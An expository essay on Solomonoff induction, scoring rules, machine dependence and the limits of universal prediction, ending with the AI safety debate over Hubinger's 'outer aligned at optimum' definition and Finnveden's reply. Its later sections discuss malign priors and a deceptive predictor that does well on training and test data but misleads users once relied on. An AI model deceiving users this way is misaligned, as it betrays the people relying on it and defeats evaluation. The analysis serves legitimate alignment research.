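# Ideal Predictors and the Choice of Data Distribution in Solomonoff-Style Induction

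## What does an ideal predictor predict, and how is it scored?

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It describes a predictor that reads a string of symbols, finds every computer program that could have produced it, and uses those programs to forecast the next symbol, giving shorter programs more weight. No computer could run this predictor, but Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, call such idealised reasoning a gold standard that real reasoners should strive for.

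An ideal predictor has unlimited computing power and makes the best possible forecasts by some stated standard. Solomonoff's predictor is one candidate. The standard must include a rule for scoring forecasts and specify the data over which to average the scores. Specifying the data is the harder part. Finnveden (2021) ran into this problem in *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* when trying to define perfect performance for an AI system that predicts text. This section begins with the scoring rule because it shows exactly where the choice of data enters.

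### Sequential prediction

*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) sets up the basic problem with strings of 0s and 1s. A predictor sees the symbols so far and gives a probability for each possible next symbol. It then sees the actual next symbol and predicts the one after that. Formally, a predictor is a function from finite strings to probability distributions over the next symbol. Given 110111, for example, one predictor might return 0.8 for a 1 and 0.2 for a 0.

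Multiplying these one-step forecasts gives a probability for every whole string. If a predictor gave 0.5, then 0.8, then 0.9 to the three symbols that arrived, it gave the three-symbol string a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. Conversely, a distribution over strings gives one-step forecasts. Let μ assign a probability to each finite string, with 1 for the empty string and μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x), so that the two continuations of a string x share its probability. Then μ(x1) divided by μ(x) is the forecast probability that a 1 follows x. Apart from technicalities about strings of probability zero, a predictor and a distribution over strings are the same mathematical object. This is convenient but can cause confusion, because the same formula can describe either a process that produces data or someone's opinion about that process.

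Rathmanner and Hutter point out that other learning problems can be written as predicting the next symbol in a string. To classify pictures, for example, we can list each picture followed by its label and end with an unlabeled picture, whose label is the next symbol to predict.

### Log loss

The usual score for a probabilistic forecast is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened:

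loss = −log₂ p(what happened)

With base-2 logarithms, loss is measured in bits. Suppose a forecaster assigns probability 0.8 to the next symbol being 1. If a 1 arrives, the loss is −log₂ 0.8, or about 0.32 bits. If a 0 arrives, the loss is −log₂ 0.2, or about 2.32 bits. A forecast of 0.5 gives a loss of exactly one bit either way. A forecast made with certainty has zero loss if it is right and infinite loss if it is wrong, and the total loss then stays infinite however good the later forecasts are.

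Losses add up over a string, and because logarithms turn products into sums, the total equals −log₂ of the probability that the predictor assigned to the whole string. The forecasts 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 above have losses of 1, 0.32 and 0.15 bits, and their total of 1.47 bits is −log₂ 0.36. Up to rounding, the total is also the length of the compressed file that one could make from the string using the predictor, since a good code uses fewer bits for more probable strings. *Universal Prediction* (Merhav and Feder, 1998) builds its survey of the field around this link with data compression.

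Some decisions are better served by other scores. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of a patient with a 10% chance of cancer, where a missed cancer has a loss of 1 and a false alarm has a loss of 0.01. The diagnosis "cancer" then has an expected loss of 0.009, compared with 0.1 for "no cancer" (they print 0.01 for the second figure, but the error doesn't change which diagnosis is better). The best answer under that score is therefore the less likely one. Log loss scores the predicted probability itself, not the decision someone makes with it.

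### The best forecast on average

Suppose a source emits a 1 with probability 0.8 at every step, whatever came before. A forecaster who always gives 1 a probability of 0.8 has a log loss of 0.32 bits when a 1 appears and 2.32 bits when it doesn't, for an average of 0.72 bits per symbol. A forecaster who always says 0.5 has a loss of 1 bit per symbol. The average loss is 0.92 bits for a forecaster who always says 0.95 and 1.34 bits for one who always says 0.99, which is worse than always saying 0.5.

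No forecast beats 0.8 here, and the reason is general. Write p(a) for the true probability of symbol a and q(a) for the forecast. The average loss splits into two parts:

Σ p(a) · (−log₂ q(a)) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

The first part, H(p) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a), is the entropy of the source. It does not depend on the forecast, so even a forecaster who knows the true probabilities incurs it. The second, D(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log₂ (p(a)/q(a)), is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the extra expected loss from using q when the truth is p. In the example the entropy is 0.72 bits, and forecasting 0.5 adds 0.28 bits.

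The divergence D(p‖q) is never negative. The proof uses the fact that ln u ≤ u − 1, with equality only at u = 1. If we set u = q(a)/p(a), multiply both sides by p(a) and sum over the symbols that can occur, the right-hand side is at most 1 − 1 = 0. The left-hand side is −D(p‖q) times a positive constant, so D(p‖q) is at least zero, and it is zero only if q equals p. Under log loss, a forecaster therefore gets the lowest average loss only by reporting the true probability.

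Sterkenburg works with a related quantity, regret, which is the extra loss of one predictor over another on a particular string. If the second predictor is the true source, the regret averaged over strings from that source is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Regret on a single string can be negative, because a wrong predictor can outperform the true source by chance.

### The string, the distribution and the belief

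In the last few paragraphs, "true" referred to the source, which nobody sees in practice. Rathmanner and Hutter use separate letters for the string that occurs (x), the distribution it comes from (μ, the "true environment") and the forecaster's estimate of that distribution (ρ). They illustrate the difference with two people, Fred and Scott, who draw balls from an urn and put each one back. Fred draws 50 white and 20 black, and Scott draws 30 white and 40 black. Fred concludes that the ratio of white to black is about 5 to 2, while Scott concludes that it is about 3 to 4. Both conclusions are reasonable given what each person saw.

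The draws correspond to the strings, the mixture of balls in the urn to the distribution, and the two ratios to the beliefs. If the urn is half white, the entropy is 1 bit per draw. Fred, who now forecasts white at 5/7, will have an average log loss of 1.15 bits per draw, and Scott, at 3/7, will have 1.01. Scott is then the better forecaster of this urn, though neither man reasoned badly. We can only judge this if we know what is in the urn, which the 140 draws do not settle.

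Scoring forecasters only on the string that actually occurred, without the urn, rewards memorisation. For example, the source above, which emits a 1 with probability 0.8, might produce the string 1111011111. We compare four forecasters on this string, the last of which has memorised the ten symbols and predicts each in turn with probability 1.

| Forecaster | Loss on this string (bits) | Average loss on ten symbols from the source (bits) |
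|---|---|---|
| Always gives a 1 probability 0.5 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Always gives a 1 probability 0.8 | 5.22 | 7.22 |
| Always gives a 1 probability 0.9 | 4.69 | 7.86 |
| Has memorised the string | 0 | infinite |

On this string alone, the forecaster who knows the true probability comes third. The forecast of 0.9 scores better because the string happened to contain nine 1s, and the memoriser scores best, with zero loss. But the source emits this exact string less than 3% of the time, and on any other string the memoriser gives probability zero to a symbol that occurs. Each of the 1,024 binary strings of length ten also has some memoriser that scores zero loss on it. Two memorisers that agree on all ten symbols can still disagree about the eleventh, and their scores so far give no reason to prefer either. Loss on the actual string therefore cannot define good prediction, although people still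 dispute whether a memoriser might count as optimal on a finite set of data.

If the source is instead a machine that prints 1111011111 every time, the memoriser is the ideal predictor, with an average loss of zero, and the forecaster who says 0.8 has a loss of 5.22 bits on each run. The string, the forecasters and the scoring rule are the same as before, so the change in distribution alone has reversed the ranking.

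Information theorists can score a predictor without assuming a true distribution. Merhav and Feder distinguish a probabilistic setting, in which a random source produces the data, from a deterministic one, in which the string is simply given and the forecaster is compared with a reference class of other predictors on that same string. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) uses the term "realizable case" for the probabilistic setting in which the unknown source belongs to a known set of distributions. The deterministic setting still requires someone to choose the reference class. If the class includes, for every string, a predictor that has memorised it, the best member always has zero loss, while any single forecaster loses at least one bit per symbol on some string. The comparison is therefore informative only if the class is restricted, and choosing which predictors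 to include is close to choosing which data to expect.

### The universal prior

A Bayesian forecaster who does not know the source lists the possible sources, weights each by its prior plausibility, and forecasts with the weighted average of their predictions. After each symbol, the forecaster multiplies each source's weight by the probability that source gave the symbol, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Suppose there are two candidates, a fair coin and the source that emits 1s with probability 0.8, each with weight 0.5. The first forecast for a 1 is 0.65. If a 1 arrives, the weights become 0.385 and 0.615, and the next forecast for a 1 is 0.685.

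Sterkenburg shows that, on every string, such a mixture's total loss exceeds that of any source on the list by at most −log₂ of that source's starting weight. This follows because a sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them. In the two-coin case, the forecaster's total loss is never more than one bit above the better candidate's, however long the string.

Solomonoff's idea was to put every computable source on the list and to set the weights by simplicity. This requires a measure of simplicity, and for that one needs a universal machine: a computer that can run every program, because it accepts a description of any other machine as input and imitates it. Fix one such machine, and let K(ν) be the length in bits of the shortest program for the source ν. The universal prior gives a string x the probability

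ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x)

where the sum runs over all the sources ν, and ν(x) is the probability that ν gives to x. Every source has some weight, and each extra bit of program halves it. The weights add up to no more than 1, provided that no program is the beginning of another. Strictly, the name "universal prior" belongs to the weights, but it is common to use it for the whole mixture.

Rathmanner and Hutter describe a second definition, which agrees with the formula above up to a constant factor. The universal machine runs an endless series of coin flips as its program, and the probability assigned to x is the chance that the output begins with x. A particular program of n bits turns up with probability 2^(−n), so short programs dominate without a separate assumption favoring simplicity.

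The list also includes programs that memorise data. Storing ten patternless symbols in a program adds roughly ten bits, which cuts its weight by a factor of about a thousand. But that penalty depends on the machine, because for any string one can design a universal machine on which a one-bit program prints it. Rathmanner and Hutter regard this as a philosophical nuisance confined to contrived machines, while Sterkenburg reports that many see the choice of machine as a main challenge for the theory.

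### Why nobody can compute it

No computer program that forecasts the next symbol can eventually learn every computable pattern, even with unlimited time and memory. Sterkenburg gives a short version of an argument for this by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Suppose such a program existed. We could then build a string by running the program at each step and writing down the symbol it gives the lower probability (or 1 in a tie). This procedure is mechanical, so the string is a computable pattern. But the program gives each symbol in the string a probability of at most one half, so its loss is at least one bit at every step and it never learns the pattern.

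For example, Laplace's rule of succession, a simple forecaster, predicts a 1 with probability (number of 1s so far + 1) / (number of symbols so far + 2). Applying Putnam's recipe to this rule produces the alternating sequence 101010..., a simple pattern that the rule never detects.

The universal mixture learns every computable pattern (Solomonoff proved a theorem about how fast), so it cannot be computable. Leonid Levin, who made Solomonoff's idea rigorous, partly recovered computability by widening the list to include programs that may stop producing output. The probability of a string under the wider mixture can then be approximated from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer. But a forecast is the ratio of two such probabilities, and the estimates of both keep rising. The approximations converge to the right value, but no one can tell at any stage how close they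 are, so "unlimited computing power" for this predictor has to mean more than a very large computer.

### The missing distribution

Even with that power granted, the universal prior is a belief, and a belief can be scored only against data from some source. Finnveden notes that defining optimal performance requires both a loss function and a distribution of data on which to evaluate it, and that the distribution is often difficult to pin down. His example is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained on internet text. Existing text covers very little of what someone could type as a prompt. If the model is scored only on existing text, a model that memorised that text would do best. If it is scored on everything someone might type, the evaluator must assign probabilities to prompts and continuations that nobody has written. We could find the urn's distribution by counting its balls, but we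 have no similar way to find the distribution of unwritten text.

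## What does Solomonoff induction assume about where its data come from?

Solomonoff's predictor starts from a belief, the universal prior. Two theorems about its performance on data support it, and both follow from one short inequality. By the first, the predictor learns the true probabilities whenever the data come from a computable source. The second compares the predictor with its rivals on each string separately, without assuming anything about the source.

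### The dominance inequality

Let μ be a computable source, meaning a distribution over strings whose probabilities a program can calculate to any accuracy. One term in the sum that defines the universal prior ξ(x) is 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x), where K(μ) is again the length of the shortest program for μ. No other term is negative, so for every string x

ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x)

The name for this property is dominance, and Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, calls it the most important property of the mixture. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides turns it into a statement about log loss:

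−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + K(μ)

This is the earlier bound for mixtures, with a starting weight of 2^(−K(μ)): the universal predictor loses at most K(μ) bits more on x than a forecaster who knows μ. If we now average over all strings of length n, weighting each by its probability under μ, we get

0 ≤ Σ μ(x) · log₂ (μ(x)/ξ(x)) ≤ K(μ)

The middle expression is the Kullback-Leibler divergence for whole strings, which is the total expected excess loss. The bound does not depend on the length n, so this total is at most K(μ) bits whether the string has 500 symbols or 500 billion.

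The predictor's forecasts converge to those of μ. The total excess loss is a sum of one-step excesses, none of which is negative on average. Its expected value stays below K(μ) however long the string, so the total is finite with probability 1 and the one-step excesses must shrink to zero. For example, forecasting 0.5 when the true probability is 0.8 has an expected excess loss of 0.28 bits. If K(μ) = 100, the expected number of steps in an infinite string with an expected excess loss at least that large is at most 100/0.28, or about 360.

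*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) directly bounds the number of wrong guesses for a source that always produces the same string. Whenever the predictor favors the wrong symbol, it gives the right one a probability of at most one half, so the probability it has assigned to the string so far falls by at least half. By dominance, that probability never falls below 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the string. If that program is 100 bits long, the predictor can guess wrong at most 100 times in total.

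Hutter extends the guarantee to any loss function with values between 0 and 1. The square root of the universal predictor's expected total loss exceeds the square root of the informed forecaster's by at most √(2K ln 2), which is 11.8 for K = 100. If the informed forecaster makes 1,000 wrong guesses on average, the universal predictor makes at most about 1,880. If the informed forecaster makes 100,000, the limit is about 107,600, so the ratio falls towards 1 as the number of wrong guesses grows.

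These bounds limit the total loss but not when the losses occur. Hutter shows that after a string of n 1s, the predictor gives a 0 a probability of roughly 2^(−K(n)), where K(n) is the length of the shortest program that prints n. This probability therefore jumps when n has a short description. If each 1 is a sunrise, the predictor gives a higher probability to the sun failing to rise on day 2^20 than on a typical day nearby. Hutter admits that this looks odd, but points out that people did expect software to fail on 1 January 2000. The sum of these jumps is finite, but Leike notes that on a computable string, the probability the predictor gives to a wrong next symbol vanishes more slowly than any computable function that tends to zero.

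### What the choice of machine does to the bound

The length K(μ) depends on the universal machine. Suppose that the source which emits a 1 with probability 0.8 takes 100 bits on machine A. Machine B has a very different instruction set and can run the source only through a 1,000-bit interpreter for A's programs, so on B the source takes 1,100 bits. (The numbers are only for illustration.) The convergence theorem holds on both machines, with these limits on the average excess loss:

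| Symbols seen | Machine A: excess per symbol, at most (bits) | Machine B: excess per symbol, at most (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| 5,000 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| 50,000 | 0.002 | 0.022 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 |

For comparison, a forecaster who always says 0.5 has an expected excess of 139 bits over 500 symbols from this source. Machine A's bound of 100 bits rules out performance this poor, but machine B's bound of 1,100 bits does not. Always saying 0.5 loses exactly 500 bits on 500 symbols, so the excess cannot be more than 500 for any binary source. Machine B's bound would therefore hold for this forecaster, who has learned nothing, and for many worse ones. For the 0.8 source, machine B's bound begins to exclude pure guessing only after about 4,000 symbols.

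The delay comes from the weights. Suppose that B's mixture contained only the 0.8 source, with weight 2^(−1100), and a fair coin, with weight 2^(−100). Each symbol from the 0.8 source shifts the odds in that source's favor by 0.28 bits on average. After 500 symbols the shift is 139 bits, but the source started 1,000 bits behind, so the mixture still forecasts almost exactly 0.5. The two sources have equal weight after about 3,600 symbols.

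The theory does not limit the gap to 1,000 bits. For any two universal machines, a constant bounds the difference in program lengths, because each machine can imitate the other. But the constant depends on the pair, and Leike observes that it can be large enough to rule out any guarantee for finite data that holds on all machines. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) gives a case where predictors based on different machines predict different next symbols. After a run of ten 0s, most people expect another 0, and in an ordinary programming language "print 0 forever" is a shorter program than "print ten 0s, then 1s". On a machine with sufficiently unnatural basic operations, which Neth calls "gruesome", the second program is shorter, and a predictor based on that machine predicts a 1.

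### If a computable source produces the data

By the convergence theorem, for every computable μ, the forecasts approach those of μ if the data come from μ. Sterkenburg calls a predictor with this property universally reliable. The assumption that the data come from a computable source is weak by the standards of statistics. It does not require the symbols to be independent or the source to behave the same way over time. Both the digits of π and rolls of a fair die come from computable sources.

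Solomonoff induction assumes that some computable process generates its data. To call this assumption universal, Sterkenburg argues, we would have to believe that we can only ever meet such data, perhaps because all of nature is computable, and that belief is hard to evaluate. Hutter, however, thinks it safe to ignore physical systems that no program could simulate, because such a system would overturn the Church-Turing thesis in the form that treats nature itself as computable.

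The theorem also assumes, without proving, that a "true" distribution μ exists, and it keeps μ separate from the predictor's belief ξ (treating ξ itself as the truth is a different proposal). Convergence does not identify μ either. Suppose one source prints 1s forever, while another tosses a fair coin once and then prints either 1s forever or 0s forever. If the data are 1111..., the predictor's forecasts converge to those of both sources, which are identical from the second symbol on. The sources differ in what would have followed an initial 0, and no further data can settle that.

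This limitation holds even for the strongest kind of convergence. Leike shows that if the source is computable, the universal predictor eventually has the right beliefs about the whole infinite future, including hypotheses such as "all ravens are black". But this result covers only the future of the string that occurred. An evaluator who wants the true probabilities of replies to prompts that nobody has typed needs predictions on other strings. Convergence would help with those only if the actual string contained enough similar cases, which is a further assumption about the data.

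### If we assume no source

The derivation needed the averaging step only to bound the expected loss. The inequality already held for each string separately before that step, so we can read μ as a rival predictor instead of the source of the data. On every finite string, whatever produced it, the universal predictor loses at most K bits more than any rival with a K-bit program.

Sterkenburg compares this with Hans Reichenbach's defense of induction. Reichenbach accepted that nobody can prove induction will succeed, but tried to show that it succeeds if any method does. The guarantee for single strings has the same structure. It restricts the forecasters to those a computer could run and leaves nature unrestricted. Restricting the forecasters seems better than restricting nature, since we have more reason to think that our methods are computable than that the world is.

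The guarantee is only relative, though. If every rival does badly on a string, the universal predictor may do badly too. Even a perfect rival may not help much. For any patternless string of 500 symbols, some rival has memorised the string and loses nothing, but its program takes at least about 500 bits. The universal predictor may then lose 500 bits or slightly more, which is no better than guessing. The comparison with the memoriser becomes useful only if the string continues as that memoriser predicts.

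This argument neither assumes a true distribution nor identifies one. The competing predictor with the lowest loss on a string need not be the process that produced it. Sterkenburg adds that the guarantee does not even make the forecasts converge on every string. For any two universal predictors of Levin's type, there are strings on which their forecasts never converge, although neither predictor's total loss ever exceeds the other's by more than a constant. The difference in total loss can stay bounded while the forecasts keep differing, because small gains and losses can keep cancelling out.

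### Data from outside the class

Most real numbers are not computable, meaning no program can print their digits. Leike considers a coin whose probability of landing 1 is such a number, r. This coin is not a computable source, so the convergence theorem does not apply. Under the coin's distribution, the long-run share of 1s is exactly r with probability 1, but the universal predictor assigns that hypothesis probability 0, and no evidence can raise that probability.

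Yet the predictor forecasts this coin well. There are fractions as close to r as we like, and every coin with a fractional bias is computable and therefore on the list. Leike concludes that the average gap between the predictor's forecasts and the coin's tends to zero. Hutter's argument for the same point gives a rate. Laplace's rule of succession is computable, so the universal predictor's total loss exceeds that of Laplace's rule by at most a fixed number of bits. For a coin of any bias, the loss of Laplace's rule exceeds that of forecasting with the true bias by an amount that grows like half the logarithm of the number of tosses. For a bias near 0.8, that is about 10 bits after a million tosses. The universal predictor's total excess therefore grows without limit, though very slowly, whereas for a computable coin it stays below K.

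The coin is an easy case because computable sources come so close to it. A harder case comes from applying Putnam's construction to the universal predictor itself, so that each symbol is the one to which it assigns the lower probability. The resulting string is fixed but not computable. A forecaster who knew the string would lose nothing, while the universal predictor loses at least one bit on every symbol. Leike uses a string of this kind, which he credits to Legg, to show that no predictor can learn everything. The guarantee for single strings still holds here, so every computable forecaster must also do badly. Since the universal predictor loses at least n bits on the first n symbols, a forecaster with a K-bit program must lose at least n − K.

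Even when the source is in the class, the convergence theorem holds only "with probability 1", which allows exceptions as long as their total probability is zero. The exceptions include freak strings, such as an unbroken run of 1s from a fair coin. For at least some universal mixtures, they also include strings that look typical of the source, so typical-looking data from a computable source are not quite enough to ensure convergence. The standard way to make "typical" precise is Martin-Löf randomness. A string is Martin-Löf random for a source if it passes every statistical test of a certain computable kind, and the source produces such a string with probability 1. Hutter and Muchnik (2004), in *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on Individual Random Sequences*, constructed a universal mixture, a computable source and a string that is random for that source, on which the mixture's forecasts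 do not converge to the source's. They also built a predictor that does converge on all the random strings, but it is not universal. Neth does not count exceptions like these against Solomonoff in particular, since Bayesian convergence theorems in general allow them.

### Putnam's two conditions

Putnam aimed his argument at Rudolf Carnap, who had tried to construct a logic of induction. In Sterkenburg's restatement, a universal method should learn every computable pattern and should itself be computable, but no method meets both conditions. This matters most for the guarantee that assumes no source, which was attractive because it compared the predictor with every method anyone could use. The universal mixture cannot be used by anyone, so it lies outside the group in which it was supposed to be the best.

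Levin's wider class of sources does not solve the problem, even though a mixture of everything in the class is itself a member. Membership requires only that a program can approximate the probabilities of whole strings from below, and Sterkenburg proves that no program can approximate the mixture's forecasts in this way.

His proof also constructs a bad string. Suppose that a program could approximate the forecasts from below. We feed the predictor 1s until the program certifies that the probability of another 1 is above one half, which must happen eventually because the predictor learns the pattern "all 1s". We then add a 0 and repeat these steps forever. The procedure is mechanical, so the string is computable and the predictor ought to learn it. But the predictor gives a probability above one half to the wrong symbol infinitely often, which is a contradiction. The forecasts are therefore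 harder to compute than the class allows. Moving to a wider class does not help, since Sterkenburg shows that the same kind of argument works at every higher level.

### Neth's dilemma

Defenders of Solomonoff induction have answers to the problem of the machine and the problem of computability, but Neth argues that they cannot give both.

The answer about machines is that the effect of choosing one over another disappears as data accumulate. Any two universal priors dominate each other up to a constant, so they agree on which events have probability zero. By a theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, two forecasters who agree on this each assign probability 1 to their beliefs converging as the data accumulate. The answer about computability is that we can approximate the ideal by stopping the search for programs after a fixed time and forecasting with the ones we have found.

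But Putnam's argument applies to any computable approximation, so each one gives probability zero to some computable string. Another approximation may give that same string a positive probability. The two then disagree about which events are possible, and the theorem no longer applies. Suppose one forecaster treats the data as tosses of a fair coin and another is certain that every symbol will be 0. If the data are 0000..., the first always gives the next 0 a probability of 0.5, and the second gives it a probability of 1. Neth cites a result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart which implies that such disagreements can grow. If one prior gives positive probability to something that another excludes, it must also give positive probability to the same evidence driving the two towards maximal disagreement. We could require all acceptable approximations to exclude the same strings, but that would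 assume something about the data beyond computability, which Solomonoff's theory was meant to avoid.

A defender might reply that the approximations are only tools for reporting beliefs, and that the beliefs are those of the true universal prior. Neth doubts that any physical agent, human or artificial, could have an uncomputable prior.

An ideal predictor avoids half of the dilemma. It has unlimited computing power by definition, so it doesn't need approximations and can keep the convergence theorem. It still faces the other half, because convergence in the limit does not determine which machine's forecasts are the ideal ones after 500 symbols.

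### Replies, and what remains of universality

Hutter concedes that forecasts for short strings can be arbitrary. But he argues that a forecaster always has prior knowledge, so we should put everything we already know, ideally all of science, before the new data and predict how the combined string continues. A 1,000-bit interpreter is negligible next to a record of billions of symbols. Hutter also cites a bound on future losses that shrinks as the past becomes more informative. In his example, every observation is the same picture, which takes a million bits to describe. The original bound allows on the order of a million errors, while the new one allows only a few after the predictor has seen the picture once, because the rest of the data is then easy to describe.

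This is a good answer for the machines people are likely to choose, but not for all machines, because for any fixed record, some universal machines have an interpreter longer than the record. Hutter therefore limits the claim to "reasonable" machines, a term the theory does not define.

Another defense derives Solomonoff's method from general principles. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, require an agent to predict by choosing programs, bet consistently, start out indifferent between programs of equal length, and keep its choice when new data agree with it. These requirements lead to Solomonoff induction, but only relative to a reference machine. Sunehag and Hutter illustrate why with a box that contains an apple, an orange or a carrot. If the code first separates fruit from vegetables and then apples from oranges, indifference at each step gives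 the carrot a probability of 1/2 and each fruit 1/4. If the code has one letter per object, each object gets 1/3. Indifference spreads probability evenly over the distinctions in the code, so the probabilities depend on which code someone chooses.

Sterkenburg concluded in March 2026 that there can be no universal prediction method. He grants only that Solomonoff's predictors are optimal among the methods that correspond to Levin's wider class of sources, and he sees no natural reason to limit the possible methods to those. He is equally doubtful about simplicity. The proof of convergence needs every source to have some positive weight, but it doesn't use the fact that simpler sources have more. Hutter defends the simplicity weights by arguing that no other prior with a short program can improve on their bounds by more than a constant, but that constant also depends on the machine.

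Sterkenburg objects to the claim that the universal predictor is a gold standard for real methods to approximate. He argues that any computable method counts as an approximation to it, given a suitable choice of machine and time limit, so the advice to approximate it rules out no computable method. He concludes that any method someone can run makes restrictive assumptions about its data, and that the useful question is which data those assumptions suit.

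## When is a predictor optimal if the data are finite?

Convergence theorems concern long strings, but every real predictor receives a finite number of inputs. A definition of optimality for those inputs therefore cannot depend on convergence. AI safety researchers argued over one such definition in 2020 and 2021. They wanted to know whether a system that predicts perfectly would also be safe, and they disagreed about what predicting perfectly means.

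### Hubinger's definition

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, separates two ways training an AI system can go wrong. The trainers may choose a bad objective, such as making as many paperclips as possible, or they may choose a good objective and still end up with a system that pursues a different one. Outer alignment means avoiding the first failure, and inner alignment means, roughly, avoiding the second. To study the choice of objective on its own, Hubinger assumes that training succeeds completely. He calls a loss function outer aligned at optimum if all models that perform optimally on it are aligned with our goals. A model here is any function from inputs to outputs, so the loss function fails if even one function with the lowest loss is harmful.

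The definition requires data on which the models perform optimally. *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* (Hubinger, 2020) specifies the limit of perfect training and infinite data. This limit is supposed to remove generalisation errors, since a model that has seen every input never has to guess about a new one.

A commenter asked which distribution the infinite data come from. The answer affects which forecast is ideal. For example, the same medical scan practically never occurs twice in a finite collection, but it recurs endlessly in infinite data. Some patients with that scan have cancer and others do not, because the scan alone doesn't determine the diagnosis. Suppose 30% of patients with that scan have cancer at the hospital that supplied the training data, and 60% do at the hospital that uses the model. A forecast of 0.3 is ideal at the first hospital, but at the second its average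 log loss is 1.25 bits, compared with 0.97 bits for a forecast of 0.6. No amount of additional data from the first hospital will correct this error.

We can be exact about which part of the distribution matters. Write P(x) for the probability of an input x. The average loss is

Σ P(x) · (average loss on x)

A model of unlimited complexity can give each input its own forecast, so it can minimise each term of the sum separately. The best forecast for x is the true distribution of answers to x, however often x occurs. The two hospitals could therefore see very different mixtures of scans and still have the same ideal predictor, as long as the distribution of answers to each scan was the same at both. But if P(x) is zero, the term for x is also zero, so every forecast for that input is equally good.

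Hubinger replied by adding a footnote to *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*. Under this footnote, the model must "always have optimal loss on all data points that it ever encounters", including inputs that arrive after training. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, assumed that this should read "could ever encounter". He pointed out that memorisation would otherwise be enough, because a model only encounters a finite number of inputs. Hubinger kept his wording. He wrote that the stronger condition was more than he needed and harder to define, because it relies on a counterfactual.

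### The memorisation objection

Suppose a model answers yes or no to questions written as 20 binary digits. There are 1,048,576 such questions, and people ask it 1,000 of them before retiring it. A table that stores the right answers to those 1,000 has perfect loss. Its other 1,047,576 entries can each be yes or no, so 2^1,047,576 tables are optimal.

Another commenter used this to support Ngo's point. Some memoriser is among the optimal models whatever the loss function, but outer alignment requires all the optimal models to be aligned. If a memoriser is never aligned, no loss function can satisfy the definition.

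We can keep Hubinger's definition if we accept the memoriser as aligned. This is less strange than it sounds, because its table correctly answers every question that anyone asks, and nobody reads the harmful entries. To meet Hubinger's standard, the table must also contain the answers to future questions, because a model that stored only the training answers would fail on the first new question.

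But the verdict then depends on which questions people happen to ask. If nobody ever asks how to treat a certain rare disease, a model that would have recommended poison counts as no worse than one that would have recommended the cure. People usually want to know whether a system is safe before they know everything they will ask it, so they need a standard that covers questions nobody has asked yet. Hubinger avoided the counterfactual but left those questions out.

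### Finnveden's reply

In an earlier survey of designs for safe AI, Hubinger argued that systems based on prediction are probably not outer aligned. He reasoned that optimal prediction is Bayesian inference on a universal prior, which may give weight to simulated agents who predict well until they can gain by predicting falsely. He applied this argument to a system that answers questions in science and engineering, and to a predictor whose inner workings people study to learn what it has discovered. He was more favorable to a system that learns to imitate a person. Finnveden objects that such a system works by predicting what the person will do and then doing it. If relying on prediction makes the first two designs unsafe, the third is unsafe too.

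Finnveden argues from Hubinger's own footnote that even if almost all universal priors are malign, the one that does best on everything it encounters is not. Different universal priors yield different predictions, so some do better than others on the data that arrive. An agent inside the prior who wants power must at some point give a worse forecast than it could have given. This increases the prior's loss, so a prior without such an agent does better. Similarly, a model that answers every science question correctly cannot work against us, because any change to its answers would make one of them wrong.

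A deceptive model can have a loss only slightly higher than that of an optimal one. Suppose two models each answer 10,000 questions. The first always gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99, for a total loss of 145 bits. The second does the same except on one question, where it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.01 and misleads the user. Its total loss is about 151.6 bits, which is less than 5% higher. The definition excludes the second model because it is not optimal, but the argument works only at the exact optimum. Finnveden accepts that in practice it is very hard to tell whether a model is optimal, because a deceptive one can do well on all the training and test data and give bad forecasts only once people rely on it. He concludes that malign priors are a problem of inner alignment, in which the standard is good but training may fail to reach it.

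The memorisation objection also applies to his argument. If a universal machine is built to print the actual data from a one-bit program, its universal prior loses at most about one bit in total on those data. Choosing the prior that does best on the actual data therefore means choosing one that already contains them. Such a predictor's answers are not misleading on the questions it receives, but nobody could have picked its prior in advance, and its success does not show how it would do on other questions.

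Optimality also doesn't determine a model's answer when several answers are equally correct. A request for a bridge design might have a thousand acceptable answers, and if the loss function accepts them all, an optimal model can choose among them by any criterion. Hubinger's definition does cover this case, because it requires every optimal model to be aligned, including those that make the worst choices. Log loss on a known distribution of answers leaves no such freedom, because only one forecast is optimal.

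### Who supplies the right answer

Finnveden concedes that his short argument leaves the meaning of optimal performance ambiguous in several ways. He distinguishes four cases by how the correct answer is labeled during training and use.

In the first case, a program can check the answer. Finnveden's example is chess, where code can determine who has won. Factoring is even simpler, since a program can check that 7 × 13 = 91 by multiplying. Finnveden calls optimal performance unambiguous in this case. That is right for questions with one checkable answer, and the distribution of questions hardly matters, because a model that answers every possible question correctly has the lowest loss under any distribution. The same standard applies easily to questions nobody has asked. Chess is less clear. The best move against a weak opponent may not be the best against a strong one, so the designer still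 has to specify the opponents.

In the second case, someone points a camera at a street, and the system predicts every bit that the camera will record. The true bits always arrive eventually, so one can define optimal performance as whatever leads to the lowest loss, without using hypothetical data. This leaves open whether the ideal predictor should name the actual outcome or give the best probabilities for someone with limited knowledge, though Finnveden doubts that the choice matters much here. The serious difficulty is that people may react to the forecasts before the camera records the result.

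In the third case, a person supplies the answer. To build ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, researchers showed images to people and recorded what they said was in them. After training, new pictures usually have no recorded label for the model to match. Finnveden suggests using the label the labeller would have given. Since people are not perfectly consistent, the ideal output is a probability for each label. If a labeller would call a blurred animal a dog 70% of the time and a wolf 30% of the time, the ideal output is 0.7 for dog and 0.3 for wolf.

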